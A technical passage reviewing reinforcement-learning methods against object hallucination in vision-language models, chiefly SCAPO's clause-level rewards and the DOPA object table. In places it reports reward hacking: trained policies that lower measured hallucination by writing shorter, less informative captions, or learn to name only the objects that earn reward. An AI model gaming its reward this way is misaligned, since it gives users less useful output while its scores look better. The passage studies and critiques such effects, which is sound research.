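They also tried rewards for visual evidence. On safety questions with ambiguous images, a keyword check raised the share of hacked answers from 30.6% to 36.7%. On charts, having a vision-language model check the evidence reduced hacking, which is encouraging for judges like Perceval. But the same model was also their evaluation judge, so this result is partly circular, like Perceval's curve.

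A simple test could show whether the policy was making fewer mistakes or just giving Perceval fewer claims to check. People, or a strong judge from a different family than Gemini, could check a few hundred answers from several points in training and count both the false claims Perceval missed and the total claims about the image.

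## Rewarding each clause against a list of what the image shows: SCAPO

A policy can lower its hallucination rate by describing less of the image. Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, which gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Afterwards a larger share of the model's statements was true, but the average number of facts in a detailed description fell from 41.63 to 31.65. With DAPO, it fell to 24.31.

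SCAPO (subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimization), from September 2026, gives each clause its own reward, which a program looks up in a table of the objects in each image. SCAPO made captions cover many more objects without making them less accurate. Its effect on hallucination was smaller, and on AMBER the share of wrong objects hardly changed.

### How whole-answer rewards shorten captions

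Suppose a model names ten objects in each caption. It gets 2% of the five obvious ones wrong and 20% of the five that are small or half hidden, so 11% are wrong overall. If the model stops after the obvious ones, the error rate drops to 2%, although 80% of the objects it now leaves out were correct. With a reward based on this rate, captions that stop early get positive advantages, so GRPO makes stopping early more likely.

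Long and colleagues blame the credit assignment problem and incomplete labels. Ordinary labels cover only some of the objects a model mentions, so many true statements receive no reward.

The same thing happened to a much larger model. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter captioner learned from overall scores that Gemini-3-Pro gave its captions. It hallucinated less often, but it left out more facts and wrote much shorter captions. When Gemini scored the captions without a reference caption, the model's score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

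Shorter captions improve CHAIR-S in particular. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of VTI, which steers a model's internal vectors during generation. VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 53% to 36%, but its captions were 18% shorter and its CHAIR-I was no better.

### A table of present and absent objects: DOPA

SCAPO's rewards come from DOPA (dense object presence and absence), a table covering 5,000 COCO training images and 160 kinds of object. It marks each kind as present or absent in each image, for 800,000 entries in total. An image contains 10.75 of the 160 kinds on average. A list of 894 aliases links synonyms and other word forms to the 160 labels.

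Long and colleagues started from the model's captions. GPT-5.5 grouped the objects in them into a draft list, and the researchers kept those that appeared often in the captions, that anyone could verify by looking, and that overlapped little with one another. Qwen3.6-27B then judged whether each image showed each object. The researchers instructed it to ignore anything the scene merely implies and to reject an object when unsure. Difficult labels got longer definitions, and one prompt covers "chair" and "bench" together so that a church pew counts only as a bench.

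Finally, people checked 30 random images for each label. If they found an error, Long and colleagues revised the prompt, repeated the labelling and drew another 30, until a sample contained no errors. This check is fairly weak, because a label with 5% wrong entries passes about one time in five and gets another chance in every round. Also, nearly half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images. For these, a random sample of 30 will more often than not contain no image that shows the object, in which case the check can't reveal whether the table misses it.

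Overlooking an object can cause true statements about it to be penalised. In the BALTO paper, Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels of their text method. Leaving 20% of the wrong tokens unpenalised lowered a combined score for faithfulness and informativeness from 53.6 to 48.7, while marking 20% of the correct tokens as wrong lowered it to 33.2. Rejecting an object when unsure risks the second, more harmful mistake, probably most often when the object is small or half-hidden.

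With the table, no judge has to run during training, and confident wording can't influence the score. The table covers 5.13 object mentions in a typical caption, compared with 2.73 for COCO's own labels.

### From clause to advantage

A program splits each caption into clauses and matches the objects in them to the table. For clause $j$, let $n_{\text{new}}$ be the number of present objects that the caption names for the first time, $n_{\text{rep}}$ the number of present objects it has already named, and $n_{\text{hal}}$ the number of absent ones. The reward has three cases:

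$$r_j = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda(n_{\text{hal}}) & \text{if } n_{\text{hal}} > 0 \\ -r_0 & \text{if the clause names no listed object} \\ r_g\,\lambda(n_{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Long and colleagues set $\lambda(n) = \min(n, 1)$, $r_h = r_g = 1$, $r_0 = 0.1$ and $r_{\text{rep}} = 0$. A clause with any wrong objects therefore gets −1, regardless of how many it has. A clause without listed objects gets −0.1. A clause with at least one new, correct object gets 1, and one that only repeats earlier objects gets 0.

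SCAPO uses $r_j$ directly as the advantage of every token in the clause, skipping GRPO's comparison of the total with those of other captions in the group.

An invented caption reads, "A woman sits at a table, a fork lies beside her bowl, and the mood is relaxed." In the image, the woman is eating with chopsticks and there is no fork. For comparison, suppose that GRPO rewards the share of correct objects, here three out of four, and that the group's rewards average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

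| Clause | Listed objects | Advantage with SCAPO | Advantage with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits at a table | woman and table, both present | 1 | −1 |
| a fork lies beside her bowl | fork absent, bowl present | −1 | −1 |
| and the mood is relaxed | none | −0.1 | −1 |

SCAPO reinforces the true clause that GRPO would penalise. It still penalises "bowl", because a correct object can't make up for a wrong one in the same clause. This strictness seems to matter little, since the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 33.3% when Long and colleagues let correct objects offset wrong ones. Removing the penalty for clauses without objects added one wrong answer out of 96, and giving repeated objects the full reward added four.

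SCAPO doesn't compare captions within a group, so its penalty remains even when they all receive the same reward, whereas Perceval's milder penalty vanishes. The drawback is that SCAPO's updates may be noisier, since subtracting a group average usually reduces noise. SCAPO also doesn't penalize a clause for errors it leads to in later clauses. If "the table is set for dinner" prompts the model to invent a fork in the next clause, SCAPO penalizes only that next clause.

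The small penalty for clauses without objects discourages vague sentences, which are another way of saying less. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared long captions by six models with detailed human descriptions. About 10% of the content in the first quarter of a caption neither matched nor contradicted anything in the human description, compared with 28% in the last quarter. Some of this was filler about a calm and pleasant atmosphere, and some was correct detail that the human writer had left out.

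SCAPO has the same difficulty telling filler from detail. Judging from DOPA's statistics, about a third of the clauses in the untrained model's captions name no listed object. SCAPO gives each of these clauses −0.1, even if the clause accurately describes something outside the list.

### Fixed datasets and fresh answers

Long and colleagues compared SCAPO with methods that learn from fixed preference pairs and with methods that use fresh answers from the current policy. The pairs came from Qwen2.5-VL's own captions, with labels by Qwen3.6-27B, and the fresh answers were scored with DOPA. Their caption score combines accuracy and coverage:

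$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2\,(1-h)\,c}{(1-h) + c}$$

where $h$ is the share of mentioned objects that are wrong (CHAIR-I) and $c$ is coverage. A model that names a single obvious object can't score well, because its coverage is close to zero.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answers | AMBER caption score | COCO caption score, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| DPO | fixed | 77.7 | 70.0 |
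| mDPO | fixed | 76.3 | 66.5 |
| SymMPO | fixed | 75.5 | 65.4 |
| OPA-DPO | fixed | 67.8 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | fresh | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | fresh | 68.3 | 47.4 |
| DAPO | fresh | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | fresh | 82.8 | 78.7 |

Training on the fixed datasets mostly worked better than training on fresh answers with whole-answer rewards, even though fresh answers should show the policy's current mistakes. Despite DPO's gain, its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%.

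A second comparison from 2026 points the other way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, trained three models, including two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Their reward for a whole answer counts wrong objects, but it also compares the answer's coverage with that of the original model's caption and falls sharply if the answer is too short or repetitive. These are the results on AMBER:

| Training | Wrong objects, 4B | Coverage, 4B | Wrong objects, 8B | Coverage, 8B |
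|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 74.2% | 7.8% | 74.7% |
| mDPO | 6.4% | 68.8% | 6.5% | 68.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 5.9% | 66.6% | 6.9% | 71.8% |
| SymMPO | 6.0% | 66.9% | 6.3% | 68.2% |
| GRPO with the SARGO reward | 7.2% | 71.5% | 6.3% | 74.2% |
| SARGO | 3.9% | 76.2% | 4.7% | 76.3% |

Here the fixed-dataset methods lost the most coverage, while GRPO kept almost all of it on the 8B model. The fixed-dataset methods followed their original settings, whereas Long and colleagues built new pairs from the model they were training, which may explain part of the reversal. The reward probably explains more, because penalizing omissions makes the policy less likely to stop early. Neither comparison therefore shows whether fresh answers are better or worse in general.

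### Whole answers, clauses and single objects

To test the unit of reward directly, Long and colleagues trained the same model in four ways and tracked both measures:

| Unit and reward | Share of wrong objects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, few wrong objects | fell to 4% | fell steeply |
| Whole answer, caption score | rose to 17% | rose |
| Single object | rose, with unstable training | rose |
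| Clause (SCAPO) | stayed under control | rose steadily |

This is direct evidence that the finest unit isn't always best. Long and colleagues explain that rewards on single objects break up the meaning of the text. Another possible reason is that the words before an object often already commit the model to naming it, so a reward on the object alone comes too late. A reward on the whole clause also affects those earlier words.

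But the four runs differ in more than the unit. The caption score puts much more weight on coverage than on accuracy when coverage is low. At the untrained model's figures on COCO (11.8% wrong objects and 50.5% coverage by DOPA's labels), gaining one point of coverage raises the score about three times as much as cutting wrong objects by one point. Guessing can therefore raise a policy's score, whatever the unit.

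The clause reward also discourages guessing, which a reward per object might not do. If a clause already names one new, correct object, naming a second adds nothing if it is right and changes the reward from 1 to −1 if it is wrong. If every object earned its own 1 or −1, naming another would raise the expected reward whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. That incentive alone could have increased both coverage and errors in the object-level run.

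A cleaner test would add up SCAPO's clause rewards and give the total to the whole caption. The paper doesn't include this control, and it shows only one run of each kind.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for different units of text, using the same preference data throughout. Each reward model was trained on preferences between whole answers and learned how much a token, segment or sentence contributed. A new segment began wherever the next token was hard to predict. With a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.1% for segments, 27.8% for tokens, 27.1% for whole answers and 25.6% for sentences.

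Segments also came first with two other models, but with those models tokens clearly beat whole answers. The "sentences" ended at commas as well as full stops, so they were closer to SCAPO's clauses than the name suggests, and they did worst on this measure. The results support using a medium-sized unit, but not clauses in particular.

Finer units can work better when the judge locates errors precisely. When Li and colleagues had BALTO penalise entire claims instead of only the wrong tokens, the combined score fell from 53.6 to 38.6, and answers became less faithful and less informative. For multi-step reasoning, however, *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for using whole paragraphs as the unit, because shorter pieces separate statements that depend on each other.

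**Adjusting a shared advantage.** SARGO shows that token-level credit can work for images too. The model scores every token of its own answer twice, once with only the image and prompt and once with object labels and human captions added. Let $a_t$ be the logarithm of the second probability over the first, limited to a fixed range and measured relative to the answer's average. The advantage becomes

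$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}\,\exp(s\,a_t)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the answer is above average both overall and on hallucination, −1 if it is below average on both, and 0 if the two disagree. A word that the extra information supports therefore gets more of the credit in a good answer and less of the blame in a bad one.

The GRPO row in the table above gives the results for the 4B model trained with the same reward but without these token weights. Adding the weights lowered the share of wrong objects from 7.2% to 3.9% and raised coverage from 71.5% to 76.2%. Unlike Long and colleagues' test, this comparison keeps the reward fixed, but the weights also add information from human captions that the reward doesn't use.

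Fine-grained credit alone doesn't prevent short answers. When SARGO kept the token weights but removed the part of the reward that guards against short and repetitive answers, only 1.7% of the objects were wrong, but coverage dropped to 58.0%.

Combining separate claim checks into one reward per caption can also help, without fine-grained credit. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. Their model scored 41.4 on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 37.4 when a judge scored the whole caption directly. Rewarding only accuracy made the captions less complete, and rewarding only completeness made them less accurate. *ClaimDiff-RL* also combines claim checks into one reward per caption, and its captions stayed longer than those of the model trained on overall scores.

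### Where SCAPO's gains come from

On AMBER, SCAPO raised coverage from 64.0% to 73.2% but lowered the share of wrong objects only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Almost all of the gain in the caption score, from 76.5 to 82.8, comes from coverage. Captions name more objects and about the same share are wrong, so each caption probably contains roughly 12% more wrong objects than before. Someone who needs captions without any errors may see no benefit. CHAIR-S would show whether they do, but Long and colleagues don't report it.

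The results on other tests are better. Measured with DOPA's labels on COCO, the share of wrong objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4% while coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. On MMHal-Bench, which isn't limited to listed objects, answers with a hallucination fell from 38 to 32 out of 96. SCAPO's descriptions contained about as many claims as the untrained model's, and a larger share of those claims were true.

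Much of the gain in coverage depends on the labels. Long and colleagues trained a second version with the same clause rewards but with COCO's labels:

| Training | Coverage by COCO labels | Coverage by DOPA labels | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 78.8% | 52.0% | 66.1% |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 73.7% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

Each version improved most on its own list, so the policy mostly learns to mention the objects that earn rewards. The larger list transferred better to AMBER, where it accounts for 7.1 of the 9.2 points gained. But GRPO used DOPA too and produced worse captions than the untrained model, so the labels weren't enough by themselves.

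Most of SCAPO's gain on yes-or-no questions comes from describing the image before answering. The SCAPO model writes a description, then answers with that description in its prompt, and reaches 87.4% accuracy on AMBER's questions. The untrained model reaches 83.9% without a description and 86.9% with one, so training adds only half a percentage point.

The method also worked on Qwen3-VL, with smaller gains. The caption score rose from 76.0 to 78.8 on AMBER and from 72.8 to 76.2 on COCO. Qwen2.5-VL's scores on general tests barely changed after SCAPO training, so the extra coverage doesn't seem to have weakened the model's other abilities.

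### What the table can't judge

DOPA records only whether an object is present, so SCAPO can't detect wrong colours, numbers or positions, and may even reinforce them. If the caption says "there is a red cup" and the cup is blue, the clause earns 1 for naming a cup, and "red" gets the same positive advantage as "cup". Rewarding a larger unit also rewards the unchecked words in it, whereas FiSAO gives the colour word no reward of its own.

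Objects outside the list cause a similar problem. If the policy invents an object that isn't among the 160 labels, the penalty is only 0.1 when that object stands alone in a clause, and there is no penalty when the clause also names a new, correct object from the list.

Building the list from the model's own captions makes the rewards frequent but limits what the policy can learn. An object that the model always overlooks never enters the list, so SCAPO can't reward the policy for noticing it. Rare hallucinations are missing too, because Long and colleagues kept only objects that the model mentioned often. They suggest adding objects from newer captions, which would catch new mistakes as the policy changes but still leave out objects it never mentions.
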